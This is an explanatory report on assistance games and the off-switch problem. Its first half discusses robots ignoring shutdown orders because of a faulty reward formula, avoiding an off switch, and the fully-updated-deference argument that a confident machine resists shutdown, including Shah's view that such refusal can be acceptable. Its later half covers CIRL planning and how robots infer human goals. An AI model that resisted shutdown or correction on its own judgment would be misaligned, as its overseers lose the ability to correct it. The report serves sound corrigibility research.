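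A missing feature is so harmful because a robot that acts on its estimate can never carry out an order that no set of weights in its model would make best (Lemma 1 of the paper). Suppose a robot can cook a woman a small, medium or large pot of soup, and its model of her preferences includes only the size of the pot. Under that model, the large pot is best if she likes bigger pots, and the small pot is best if she likes smaller ones. She orders the medium pot because it fits on the refrigerator shelf. The robot has no feature for the shelf, so it treats her order as a mistake and never makes the medium pot, however many times she asks. Adding features gives the robot more possible reasons for an order, which probably explains why it then obeys more. Milli and colleagues recommend erring toward models that are too complex rather than too simple.

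They also propose a test for whether a robot's model is too simple. The robot obeys every order for an initial period. For each order, it works out the maximum likelihood weights from that order alone and checks whether it would have obeyed using those weights. With an adequate model, it should almost always find that it would have. If the share is clearly below 100%, the robot concludes that its model is missing something and obeys from then on. In the soup example, ten orders for the medium pot would produce ten failures. In a simulation that used the first ten orders as the trial period, the test improved the results of robots with missing features and did not worsen those of the others.

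The test compares the human's orders with the robot's own description of the world, so it cannot reveal errors in that description. Carey describes a robot whose software confuses a good action with a bad one and performs the bad one whenever it chooses either. The human always orders the good action. The robot registers perfect agreement, passes the test and keeps performing the bad action indefinitely. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will ignore every shutdown order.

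### A sign error that makes shutdown look like a mistake

In Carey's main scenarios, a programmer makes an error in the reward function. The scenarios are abstract, so here is a kitchen example that fits their numbers. The robot can make a plain sauce, worth 1, or a peanut sauce, worth 2 if no guest is allergic and −50 if one is. There is a 50% chance that a guest is allergic. The woman knows whether one is, and the robot has to learn it from her orders. The correct formula for the value of the peanut sauce is 2 − 52θ, where θ is 1 if a guest is allergic and 0 otherwise. In one robot out of ten, the programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus.

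| Robot | Guest allergic? | Probability | True value of peanut sauce | Value by the robot's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | No | 45% | 2 | 2 |
| Working | Yes | 45% | −50 | −50 |
| Faulty | No | 5% | 2 | 2 |
| Faulty | Yes | 5% | −50 | 54 |

The faulty robot always chooses peanuts, since both 2 and 54 are more than 1. Suppose the woman can also order it to shut down, which is worth 0, once it has started on the peanut sauce. The robot assumes that she gives a random order less than 1% of the time and the best order otherwise. Under its formula, no value of θ makes stopping the best choice, so when she tells it to stop, it takes the command for one of her rare errors and carries on. The evenings when this happens reduce the average by 2.5 on their own, and the overall average is −1.05 even if her orders are ideal.

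The one-round theorem does not cover this case because it requires a perfectly rational human. This robot allows for a tiny rate of human error, which is enough for it to dismiss a correct command. The theorem in *Should Robots be Obedient?* does not apply either, because it assumes that the robot updates its beliefs correctly from a correct model, and the faulty robot's beliefs will never converge on the truth.

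A faulty prior does similar damage. If the formula is right but the prior gives an allergy a probability of zero, no order can change the robot's mind. If the prior allowed one chance in ten million, and the robot expected her to order wrongly once in 200 times, three independent orders to stop would be enough. She can therefore correct a prior that is far too confident, as long as it doesn't rule out the truth and she has time to repeat herself.

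### What Carey asks designers to rely on

The simplest repair is to hard-code the robot to shut down on command, regardless of what it calculates is best. The woman can then order the plain sauce every evening and stop the robot if it reaches for the peanuts. A working robot earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9.

This works only if the robot cannot avoid the switch. If a faulty robot can start the sauce in another room where the command does not reach it, it will, and the average becomes negative again. Carey tried two ways of removing this incentive. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes working robots shut down too, instead of making dinner. The second method, a naive form of "utility indifference", gives the robot the same reward for shutting down as it expected to get by continuing once it had reached the switch. The robot then lets itself be stopped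 if avoiding the switch has even a slight disadvantage. But if it can gain anything by avoiding the switch, for example by reusing the switch's parts, it will avoid it.

Carey wants shutdown to depend on one small module, simple enough for engineers to verify rigorously, instead of on the whole prior and reward function. The module watches for shutdown commands and can override the robot's actions. Carey does not require the robot to shut down if every part of it is broken. But even when the reward, the prior or the list of actions is wrong, the rest of the system must have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and some small incentive to keep it. Carey thought such a system could probably be described as an assistance game, but did not build one.

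Several later designs also separate shutdown from the robot's estimate of what people want. Benavoli and colleagues add a shutdown command to the human's message and treat it as an emergency stop, whose value does not depend on the task. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) modifies a system's existing goal so that the system accepts shutdown even when it is certain of its reward. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a guarantee for a version of the off-switch game in which the robot has a small set of separate reward functions. Learning those functions accurately remains difficult, so specification errors can still do harm.

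### The objection from fully updated deference

Even a robot without errors may stop deferring once it has learned enough. This is the main objection to assistance games from Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which researches the dangers of advanced AI. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, gives the argument in detail.

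A powerful machine considers three goals equally likely to be the right one. It starts pursuing the first, sees its programmers reach for the switch, and concludes that the first goal is wrong. The other two are now equally likely. Some invented numbers show how it then reasons:

- If it picks one of the two remaining goals, it earns 100 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, or 50 on average.
- If it aims for a compromise between them, it earns 40.
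- If it shuts down, people pursue the right goal themselves, less skillfully than the machine would, and achieve 60.

Shutting down is the best of these options, which is the argument for using uncertainty to make machines defer. However, the machine can also avoid being shut down, observe people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal for a payoff of 100. Because it can foresee this from the start, it has a reason to resist shutdown now.

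A designer might try to block this by making the right goal impossible to learn. Arbital explains that this fails because shutting down is attractive only if people will act on the right goal afterwards, and if they do, the machine can learn it by watching them.

The same incentive appears in small games. In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (2022), Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave extend the off-switch game to 100 rounds. When the human rejects the robot's first proposal and tells it to shut down, the robot learns only that this proposal was bad. It may have a better one, so it does nothing for a round and then proposes something else. Freedman and Gleave restore deference by also letting the human answer "wait". A rational human who thinks the robot may still be useful will say "wait", so the robot can infer from a shutdown order that it has nothing worthwhile left to offer. This fix fails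 if the human might confuse the two answers.

### The reply that a well-informed robot should sometimes refuse

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah accepts that an assisting robot may refuse to be switched off, and sees nothing wrong with that if the robot's model is correct. Devoted parents would not oblige a toddler who, in a rage, wished them dead. People distrust machines that pursue a fixed goal because they expect the goal to be wrong, but a robot with a correct model would spend a long time making sure. With billions of years ahead of it, a machine could sensibly spend a thousand of them learning a single fact if that fact had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of everything it did afterwards. Thorstad similarly defines the shutdown problem relative to particular circumstances, because the desirable response to a shutdown request varies.

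Russell's answers appear in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post that includes an exchange with Yudkowsky. Russell argues that staying on to gather information is itself an action that people might object to, for example because it uses scarce resources or blocks a railway line. Unless the machine is certain it will do no harm, it should announce the plan and let people stop it. He also argues that a machine can become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers gave every better goal a probability of zero. He adds that if the machine's final goal were only slightly wrong, so that people got 99.9% of what they could have had, they would probably still be far better off than without the machine.

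Yudkowsky replied that a machine stops collecting evidence when more is no longer worth the effort, possibly well before it is certain. It then acts on the average of the goals it still considers possible. Yudkowsky expects that average to be disastrously far from human values under any learning rule anyone can currently write. A perfect rule would produce a machine that needs no correction, but if the programmers had left out one line, the machine would not let them add it.

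### What a correct model has to rule out

Both sides agree on more than the exchange suggests. A fully informed robot with a correct model overrules the woman only when she is mistaken, as in the last row of the soup-and-salad table, whereas Carey's faulty robot overrules her when she is right. Both robots have calculated that her order is an error, and nothing in either calculation would reveal which robot has the wrong formula. According to Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky is right if the machine can end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct, and Russell is right otherwise.

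Gleave makes the same connection with an example about ice cream. A robot that is convinced its owner loves vanilla will not change its mind when she asks for chocolate, and may decide she is embarrassed by her plain tastes. If it were still unsure, her request could persuade it.

The peanut example shows how demanding the condition is. Suppose the robot knows for certain whether a guest is allergic, cannot bypass the switch, and serves a woman who wrongly orders a shutdown once in 200 times. If the robot is allowed to overrule her, it occasionally saves a good peanut sauce, which gains 0.005 per evening on average. But if the robot has the sign error, the same freedom loses almost 25 per evening on average. Allowing it to overrule her is therefore worthwhile only if fewer than about one robot in 5,000 has the error. If a toddler gives the orders by flipping a coin, the threshold is one in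 25. In Carey's scenario, one robot in ten is faulty, so the robot should not be allowed to overrule even the toddler.

Russell's essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* says that a robot solving an assistance game is guaranteed to have non-negative value for people only under assumptions about its prior, including which rewards the prior allows for. Alex Turner's 2019 review of Russell's book, *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"*, reports proposals to make sure that the true reward is among the possibilities and to let the robot add features it did not know about. Turner considers these only a partial answer, because the approach needs many components to be nearly right. Shah also concedes that nobody knows how to correctly specify the space of possible rewards, or how human behavior relates to it, and that a small mistake might be enough to cause disaster.

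Neth points out that this undermines the purpose of the off-switch game, which was that designers would not have to write down human preferences correctly because the robot would defer to people anyway. If the robot accounts for misleading answers, whether it defers depends on its prior, and a correct prior over human preferences is presumably as hard to write down as the preferences themselves.

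### The verdict on deference

The robot defers less in both situations, but the consequences for the human are very different. If the robot's model is correct, it obeys less as it learns, and the human benefits on average. Freedman and Gleave found that robots that failed their strict test of deference usually paused or asked again rather than carrying out the plan she had rejected. If the model is wrong, the robot may carry out the plan she is trying to stop, and further orders may not stop it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still cites Carey's result as a limit on what the off-switch theorem can promise.

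The remedies proposed so far cover particular errors. Extra features and a trial period of obedience protect against a model that omits something the human cares about, and maximum likelihood estimation protects against a wrong noise level. In Carey's scenarios, where the reward formula itself is wrong, the only remaining protection is a shutdown mechanism that works independently of the robot's judgment and that the robot has no reason to avoid.

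## Computing the robot's policy for a human who is not optimal

*Should Robots be Obedient?* assumes that the robot's actions don't affect later situations, so the robot can choose each action separately. In a kitchen, early steps limit later ones, and the woman can adjust her behavior to what she expects the robot to do. The robot then needs a policy that gives its next action for every state of the kitchen and every belief about her goal. Whether joint optimality holds depends on how the robot computes this policy.

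### A coordinator who instructs both players

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues computed such policies by imagining a coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the woman a decision rule, which lists an action for every goal she might have. If her goal could be a sandwich or soup, one rule is "add bread for a sandwich and tomatoes for soup". The coordinator's task is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the single-decision-maker problem mentioned earlier.

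This method assumes that the woman carries out her rule exactly. If she sometimes adds bread when she wants soup, the robot wrongly takes the bread as proof that she wants a sandwich, and its policy is no longer the best response to her. She must also know which rule the coordinator picked. Without that agreement, as Fisac and colleagues explain, the robot needs a belief about her goal, she needs a belief about the robot's belief, the robot needs a belief about that, and so on without end. (Players can also learn to coordinate as they go, though Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, could guarantee only about 63% of the best joint reward and proved that a better guarantee is computationally intractable.)

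The coordinator also has many options to consider at each step. If the woman can add one of three ingredients or wait, she has four actions. With four possible recipes, there are 4⁴ = 256 decision rules, and pairing each rule with one of the robot's four actions gives 1,024 options. Each additional recipe multiplies that number by four.

### A noisy human inside the planning equation

Fisac and colleagues replaced the coordinator's instructions to the woman with a prediction of what she will do. Planning methods of this kind rely on the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a situation equal to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Their version has four parts:

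1. The woman is pedagogic and chooses by the Boltzmann formula, so her Q takes account of what the robot will learn from each action.
2. The robot updates its belief by multiplying the probability of each goal by the chance that a woman with that goal would have acted as she did, and then rescaling.
3. The robot takes the action with the highest expected Q under its belief.
4. Q equals the immediate reward plus the discounted average of Q at the next step, given the robot's new belief and both players' next choices.

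These definitions are circular because the human's choices depend on how the robot will interpret them, and the right interpretation depends on her choices. Fisac and colleagues work backward from the end of the task and look at each step for a fixed point, meaning a set of choices and interpretations that are consistent with each other.

The soup-and-salad case in which a literal robot could not be corrected shows how this works. The robot gives soup a probability of one quarter. Either dish can begin with tomatoes, but only salad can begin with spinach. After the woman's first step, the robot finishes a dish, which is worth 1 if it is the one she wants and 0 otherwise. Suppose the robot interprets tomatoes as a request for soup. A woman who wants salad then has a reason to chop spinach, so tomatoes become a reliable sign of soup. This is a fixed point, but there is also a worse one. If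 the robot makes salad whatever she does, she has no reason to prefer either vegetable and picks one at random, so the robot is right to ignore her choice. Fisac and colleagues leave open how to choose between such fixed points.

They also assume that the woman sees the robot's action before she commits to her own, because people can usually tell from the start of a robot's movement where it is going. And they assume that she can work out what the robot currently believes. Real people can only estimate this, and the model includes their errors in the noise.

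In the cooking game with four recipes, a noisy pedagogic human and a pragmatic robot made the right dish 97% of the time at τ = 0.2, compared with 46% for the literal pairing. The figures were 70% and 38% at τ = 0.4, and 29% and 24% at τ = 1. Teaching therefore helps a great deal when errors are rare, but the benefit becomes very small as they grow common. At τ = 0.4, the pedagogic human and pragmatic robot did about as well as a literal pairing in which the human never makes a mistake.

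### Starting from the robot's own plan

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way around the circularity. While it is planning, the robot already knows how it would respond to anything the woman might do, because those responses are part of the plan under consideration. One such plan is "add meat now; then add bread if she adds bread, and tomatoes if she adds tomatoes". The woman knows her own goal and sees the state of the kitchen, so once the plan is fixed, the robot can calculate what each of her actions would be worth to her. The method evaluates a plan in five steps:

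1. Take a plan that specifies the robot's current action and a follow-up plan for each action the woman might take.
2. For each possible goal θ and each of her actions a, calculate Q(a; θ), the value of the follow-up plan in the state that results.
3. Insert a human model π, which converts these values into the probability of each action.
4. The value of the plan for a woman with goal θ is then V(θ) = R + γ · Σ π(a | Q) · Q(a; θ), where R is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor and the sum runs over her actions.
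5. Once this calculation has worked back from the end of the task to the present, weight the values for the different goals by the robot's belief, and choose the plan with the highest average.

π can be any rule that depends only on the human's action values. For a rational human, π puts all the probability on her best action, and the sum in step 4 becomes the largest Q. For a noisily rational human, π is the Boltzmann formula. π could also describe someone who takes the best action nine times out of ten and otherwise picks at random.

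In the soup-and-salad example, the robot has two sensible plans. It can make soup after tomatoes and salad after spinach, or it can always make salad. The table gives the chance that the robot makes the right dish under each plan.

| The woman | Tomatoes mean soup | Always salad |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipates the robot's plan, τ near 0 | 100% | 75% |
| Anticipates the robot's plan, τ = 0.5 | 88% | 75% |
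| Anticipates the robot's plan, τ = 1 | 73% | 75% |
| Literal and perfectly rational | 62.5% | 75% |

With a rational human, the robot chooses the first plan, which avoids the bad fixed point. It keeps this plan until her noise level reaches about 0.9. Beyond that, her signal is too unreliable to outweigh the robot's initial belief, and it makes salad no matter what she chops.

### What the new update saves

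The robot now calculates the woman's behavior instead of searching through every rule she might follow, so it compares only its own actions. In the kitchen example, this reduces the options per step from 1,024 to four. Malik and colleagues proved that the change reduces the time and memory needed for each planning step by a factor of A^G, where A is the number of actions open to her and G is the number of possible goals.

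Malik and colleagues timed both methods on a cooking game with two ingredients. With three recipes, the old method took 394.5 seconds and the new one took 0.11. With four recipes, the old method ran out of memory, while the new one solved the six-recipe game in about 0.3 seconds. The same change also speeds up approximate planners, which sample possible futures instead of examining all of them. Using these planners, they solved a game with about ten billion states.

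Lazarski and Fernández Fisac judge that, even after the exponential saving, planning over the robot's beliefs is too slow to do while the robot is working. Their own shortcut is much faster, with a running time that grows in proportion to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions. It first checks whether the game is one it can solve exactly. However, its guarantee assumes a human whose noise level approaches zero, so it does not replace the slower method for people who make mistakes.

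### Good plans that backward planning discards

Malik and colleagues present the general update as a way to find the robot's optimal policy for a suboptimal human, but their optimality theorem covers only a rational human, because the proof depends on her always taking the action with the highest value. The difficulty with other humans is pruning, in which a planner working backward from the end saves work by discarding any follow-up plan that is worse than another in every situation. This is safe with a rational human because improving what happens after one of her actions can never make the team worse off, but such an improvement can make the team worse off when the human is noisy.

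Suppose the woman can start dinner with fresh or canned tomatoes. With the robot's help, the dinner is worth 1 with fresh tomatoes and 0.8 with canned. At τ = 0.2 she picks fresh tomatoes 73% of the time, and the average dinner is worth 0.95. If the robot is committed to throwing the dinner away when she opens a can, and she knows this, she picks fresh tomatoes more than 99% of the time and the average rises to 0.99. The best plan at the outset therefore includes a threat that would be senseless to carry out. A backward planner never finds this plan because it has already rejected throwing the dinner away as a bad response to canned tomatoes.

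*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2021) proves a general version of this point in a closely related model, where the robot announces its policy before the human chooses hers. If she is rational, the two can still achieve the best joint policy. If she is noisily rational, or picks at random some of the time, there may be no robot policy that is best from every state, and efficient backward planning requires one. The paper offers approximate algorithms instead, and in its tests, allowing for the human's errors reliably improved the results.

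Few people would want a kitchen robot that threatens to throw away their dinner, and giving up the threat in this example loses less than 0.05. The computed policy can still be good, but it is not guaranteed to be the best, even when the robot knows exactly how the woman errs.

### Robots paired with humans they did not expect

The loss can be larger when the robot has the wrong model of the human. Malik and colleagues tested this in a simulation with three ingredients and four recipes. They trained four robots, one for each combination of pedagogic or literal and rational or noisily rational human. They then tested every robot with every kind of human and recorded how often the pair made the right recipe.

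| Actual human | Robot expects a rational teacher | Robot expects a noisy teacher | Robot expects a rational literal human | Robot expects a noisy literal human | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational teacher | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 94% |
| Noisy teacher | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% | 91% |
| Rational literal human | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% | 70% |
| Noisy literal human | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% | 41% |

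The human's behavior affected success far more than the robot's model of her did. Averaged over the four robots, success was above 90% when she taught, about 70% when she was rational but did not teach, and about 40% when she neither taught nor chose rationally. Averaged over the four humans, three of the robots succeeded about 76% of the time, and the fourth, which modeled the human as noisy and literal, succeeded 66% of the time. The fourth robot did the best of the four with a human who fit its model and the worst with the others, presumably because it treated deliberate signals as accidents.

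Small differences in the table mean little. With a rational literal human, the robot that expected a teacher scored 74% and the robot with the correct model scored 70%. An optimal policy for the correct model cannot do worse on average than any other policy, so this gap is probably due to chance.

Malik and colleagues conclude that teaching makes the pair more robust to human error. Noise lowered the average by 3 points when the human taught and by 29 when she did not. Part of this difference may come from the Boltzmann formula, which assumes that people are more careful when more is at stake. A teacher knows that a misleading first step could ruin the dinner, so she seldom takes one. A literal human may see little difference between two first steps, in which case even slight noise can change which one she takes.

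A follow-up experiment used 20 kinds of simulated human, with several types and amounts of random error. Half also had a systematic bias toward waiting, because the simulation gave them a small bonus each time they waited. As before, pairs with a teaching human did much better, and errors lowered their performance less.

How much noise the robot expects in the human's behavior matters even when the human makes no errors. In the grid navigation task described earlier, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how rational the robot expected its teacher to be, and the robot lost the least reward at an intermediate setting. A robot that expects random behavior learns nothing from a demonstration, while one that expects perfection predicts the same path for many different goals, so the teacher cannot show it which goal she has.

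### A pilot with twelve people

All the humans in these experiments were simulated. Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which 12 people, ten of them with a technical background, played the cooking game with two virtual robots. One robot had been trained to expect a teacher and the other to expect a literal human. Each game lasted two steps, and the number of possible recipes ranged from two to five.

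Across all the games, the robot that expected teaching was only marginally more successful (p = 0.08). It did significantly better with five recipes, but there was no clear difference with fewer. Ten of the 12 participants preferred it. Many said they had behaved much the same way with both robots, and one described choosing ingredients that would rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible.

The experimenters had told the participants which robot was a "student" that expected to be taught and which was an "observer". The pilot therefore shows that some people can teach a robot in a very short task when they know it expects to be taught. It provides little evidence about people who don't know how the robot will interpret their actions. The next section covers whether a robot should assume that people teach.

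### The verdict on joint optimality

Joint optimality is preserved even if the human is not rational, provided the robot knows the rule that turns the human's action values into choices, including the rule's noise level. Kleine Büning and colleagues eased this requirement by having their robot estimate the noise level along with the reward, though they still assumed the Boltzmann form. Even with the right rule, a planner is guaranteed to find the best plan only if it compares complete plans without pruning, which is feasible only in tiny games.

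The woman still has to anticipate the robot. The values of her actions depend on the robot's planned responses, so the calculation assumes she knows that plan, even if she often makes mistakes when choosing an action. In one of the solutions that Malik and colleagues computed, she signals that she wants a sandwich by doing nothing on her first turn. Someone using the robot for the first time would probably not know to do this. In the soup-and-salad example, a robot that takes tomatoes to mean soup makes the right dish only 62.5% of the time for a literal human who makes no mistakes. It would have been right 75% of the time if it had ignored her. Hadfield-Menell later concluded that assistance games need solutions that still work when people use a different strategy from the one the robot expects.

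None of this work tested deference. The simulated robots had no off switch, and the experiments counted only correct recipes. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call their robot "corrigible", but they mean that the human can correct its belief about her goal, not that she can switch it off.

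## People who teach the robot and people who do not

A designer usually can't know in advance whether the person using a robot will teach it. Some people choose their actions to show the robot what they want, and others simply do the task. A literal robot, which assumes the person is just doing the task, may miss a signal. A pragmatic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, may see a signal in an action that wasn't meant as one. Milli and Dragan asked which mistake does more harm.

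In their example, a robot watches someone walk to a destination and must infer whether walking on the grass is acceptable. The pavement is always acceptable. If the grass is too, a literal human is equally likely to take either, while a pedagogic human always takes the grass to show that she can. Suppose the robot sees her take the pavement. A literal robot lowers the probability that the grass is acceptable from one half to one third. A pragmatic robot lowers it from one half to zero, because a teacher would have used the grass if she could. If she is literal, the pragmatic robot has become certain even though she might have taken the pavement by chance. If she is pedagogic, the literal robot has learned too little, but its belief has moved in the right direction.

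### A ranking of the four pairings

Let U(human, robot) be the expected payoff that a pair shares. Milli and Dragan proved that in any game with a shared payoff,

U(pedagogic, pragmatic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pragmatic).

Each inequality takes one step:

1. The pragmatic robot is by definition the best response to a pedagogic human. With her, it does at least as well as a literal robot.
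2. The pedagogic human adapts her behavior to a literal robot, and this never makes the pair worse off than if she had stayed literal.
3. The literal robot is the best response to a literal human. Replacing it with a pragmatic robot cannot raise the payoff.

So a literal robot with a teacher always does at least as well as a pragmatic robot with someone who is not teaching.

The proof doesn't require the human to teach well, only that her teaching not lower the payoff with a literal robot. The payoff can be the reward the pair earns or the accuracy of the robot's guess about her goal. The proof requires more of the robots, each of which must respond optimally to an exact model of the human it expects.

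The pragmatic robot appears in both the best and the worst pairing in the ranking, so which robot to build depends on how many people teach and how closely they match the robot's model of a teacher.

A designer who controls both the teacher and the learner can build the best pairing. Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, trained one simulated robot arm to teach another to arrange three blocks in 35 ways. Each arm earned extra reward whenever it could infer its own goal from its own movements. This pair learned faster than an ordinary teacher and learner, especially when demonstrations were few. However, both were programs, and the learner was only loosely "pragmatic", because it practiced recognizing its own goals instead of reasoning about a teacher.

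### Sixty people on a grid

The human data come from an experiment in *Showing versus Doing*, by Ho, Littman and colleagues. Sixty people each moved a circle across a grid to a yellow tile worth 10 points. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), which gives eight possible reward functions. After a practice phase, the experimenters told every participant which colors were safe. Half the participants earned points only for their own path. The other half also learned that a second person would watch their path, infer which colors were safe and then play on a new grid, and that this person's points would count toward the participant's bonus. The analysis left out two people because of recording errors.

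People showing the task visited a wider variety of safe colors and returned to tiles more often, 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for people only doing the task. Both groups earned about the same number of points on their own grids, so teaching barely lowered their scores. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm (a literal robot) recovered the rewards more accurately from the paths of people showing the task, which agrees with the second step of the ranking.

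Milli and Dragan gave these demonstrations to a literal and a pragmatic robot. They took both human models from Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*. The literal human follows the Boltzmann formula. The pedagogic human does too, but she also values each increase in a literal robot's belief in the true reward function. Each robot guessed the most probable of the eight reward functions, and Milli and Dragan counted the correct guesses. From most to least accurate, the pairings were:

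1. literal robot, people who were trying to teach;
2. pragmatic robot, people who were trying to teach;
3. literal robot, people who were not;
4. pragmatic robot, people who were not.

The first two pairings are in the opposite order from the one the theory predicts. The gap between them was not statistically significant, so the pragmatic robot may not be worse with teachers, but it showed no advantage even with the people it was designed for. The difference between the two mismatched pairings, first and fourth, was significant and in the direction the proof requires. The pragmatic robot did better than the literal one when simulated teachers followed the pedagogic model exactly, so its failure to do better with real teachers came from differences between them and the model.

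Expecting a teacher did help human observers slightly. In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) showed the same demonstrations to new participants, who judged whether each color was safe. They told some participants that the demonstrator was trying to show them the answer, and told the rest nothing about the demonstrator's intentions. The odds of a correct judgment were about 1.5 times higher when the demonstrator really had been showing, and 1.14 times higher when the observer expected this. The second effect is small, but there was no sign that it reversed when observers expected teaching from a demonstrator who had not been teaching, the pairing in which the ranking predicts the most harm. Simulated literal and pragmatic observers of the same demonstrations followed the same general pattern. However, Ho and colleagues scored each color separately, while Milli and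 Dragan counted a guess as correct only if all three colors were right. The pragmatic robot's lack of an advantage in Milli and Dragan's test may therefore depend on the scoring or on details of its model, so it is weak evidence against pragmatic interpretation in general.

### Where the model of teachers goes wrong

Milli and Dragan suspected that people who are trying to teach sometimes act literally, so they checked whether a literal or a pedagogic model fit each person better. The literal model fit better for 89.7% of the people who were only doing the task, but the pedagogic model fit better for only 70.0% of those who were trying to teach.

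They then simulated two kinds of mixed population. In the first, each demonstration came from the pedagogic model 70% of the time and from the literal model 30% of the time. The pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed.

In the second, each person mixed the two models, choosing at each step a pedagogic action with probability α and a literal one with probability 1 − α. An α of 0.5 fit the teachers best as a group, and even 0.01 or 0.99 fit far better than either pure model. The pragmatic robot was right 97% of the time when every simulated person had an α of 0.5, and 90% of the time when each had the α that best fit one real participant. The individual values tended to cluster in two groups, so the average describes most teachers poorly. The literal robot was again unaffected.

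The mixtures explain only part of the result. In these simulations, the pragmatic robot was still more accurate than the literal one even after losing ten points, but with real teachers it was not. Real teachers must differ from the model in other ways that Milli and Dragan did not identify. One possible source of the difference is the model's settings, which Ho and colleagues chose so that the simulated paths looked broadly like human ones.

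Milli and Dragan tried to repair the pragmatic robot by giving it the mixture model, which predicts people much better, but the robot's guesses were no more accurate than before.

### Better predictions and worse inferences

A model can predict what someone will do more accurately without inferring more accurately why she does it. Milli and Dragan proved this with a data set of nine observations, which we can illustrate with the kitchen example. The woman wanted soup on three evenings and salad on six. The table shows her first step on each evening and the probabilities that two human models assign to it.

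| | Purée tomatoes | Toast bread | Chop spinach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup: evenings observed | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Soup: both models | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Salad: evenings observed | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Salad: model 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Salad: model 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 matches her habits exactly, and it gives the nine first steps four times the probability that model 2 does. Now let a robot infer the dish from the first step, starting with even odds. Under both models, puréed tomatoes prove soup and spinach proves salad, so only the three evenings that began with bread matter. Model 1 leaves the odds even on each of them, and the probability it assigns to the three correct answers together is (1/2)³ = 0.125. Model 2 makes salad twice as likely as soup. She wanted soup on one of the three evenings and salad on two, so its figure is 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.148. The worse predictor is better at inferring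 the dish. (The published proof has one factor of 2/3 too many, which would reverse the comparison.)

In this example, model 2's mistake happens to compensate for an error in the robot's prior, which treats soup and salad as equally likely although she wanted salad twice as often. If the robot started from the true frequencies, model 1 would also score 0.148 and model 2 would fall to 0.128. With an accurate prior, a perfect human model gives the best inferences on average. Two imperfect models can still rank differently on the two tasks. For instance, a model might be very good at predicting which hand she uses but poor at predicting which vegetable she picks, and only the vegetable reveals the dish.

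In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked how large the resulting errors can be when a robot infers reward by maximum likelihood. They first showed that if actions vary continuously, then for any set of demonstrations there could be a human who differs from the robot's model by an arbitrarily small amount but whose reward the robot gets badly wrong. But this human has to deviate from the model at exactly the actions the robot happened to observe.

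Their second result excludes such cases by assuming that the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further never makes that action attractive again. Under this assumption,

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the human and the model.

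Here c measures the strength of the curvature. The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In tests on grids and a simulated lunar lander, including some with human demonstrations, small errors in the model led to small errors in the reward.

The bound on the error tightens as the human model improves, which gives designers a reason to keep improving the model. But an improvement can increase the actual error even as it lowers the bound. Hong and colleagues also mention a simple navigation problem that violates the assumption.

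### A goal that no action can reach

According to the ranking and Milli and Dragan's test, the literal robot is safer. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that people have more control over the outcome with a pragmatic robot, even if its model of them is inaccurate, because it responds more strongly to what they do.

Their argument starts from the general form of the inference ceiling described in the first section. Suppose k actions are equally good first steps toward the woman's true goal, and all of them are also among the m best first steps toward another goal. When she takes one of the k, a literal robot multiplies the odds of her true goal by at most m/k. If both goals have the same best first steps, m equals k and the robot learns nothing.

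In their block-building game, the woman and the robot have built a tower of two blocks and will each add one more, with the woman going first. Goal A needs two blocks at the side, while goal B needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point.

| Her block | Robot's block | Payoff if she wants A | Payoff if she wants B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Side | 2 | 0 |
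| Side | Top | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Side | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Top | −2 | 0 |

If she wants A, only a side placement is right. If she wants B, she can start with either, and a literal human picks one at random. Suppose the robot initially gives A a probability of 0.2. The payoffs below are this report's own calculations and assume a human who makes no mistakes.

| Human | Robot | Payoff if she wants A | Payoff if she wants B | Expected payoff |
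|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Literal | Literal | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Literal | Pragmatic | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |

The last column follows Milli and Dragan's ranking, with a tie in the middle. The earlier columns show what Lazarski and Fernández Fisac object to. If the woman puts her block on top, the literal robot concludes that she wants B and adds a block at the side. If she puts it at the side, the robot's probability for A rises only from 20% to 33%, so it adds a block on top. Either way they build B, so the literal robot never completes A and teaching does not help her.

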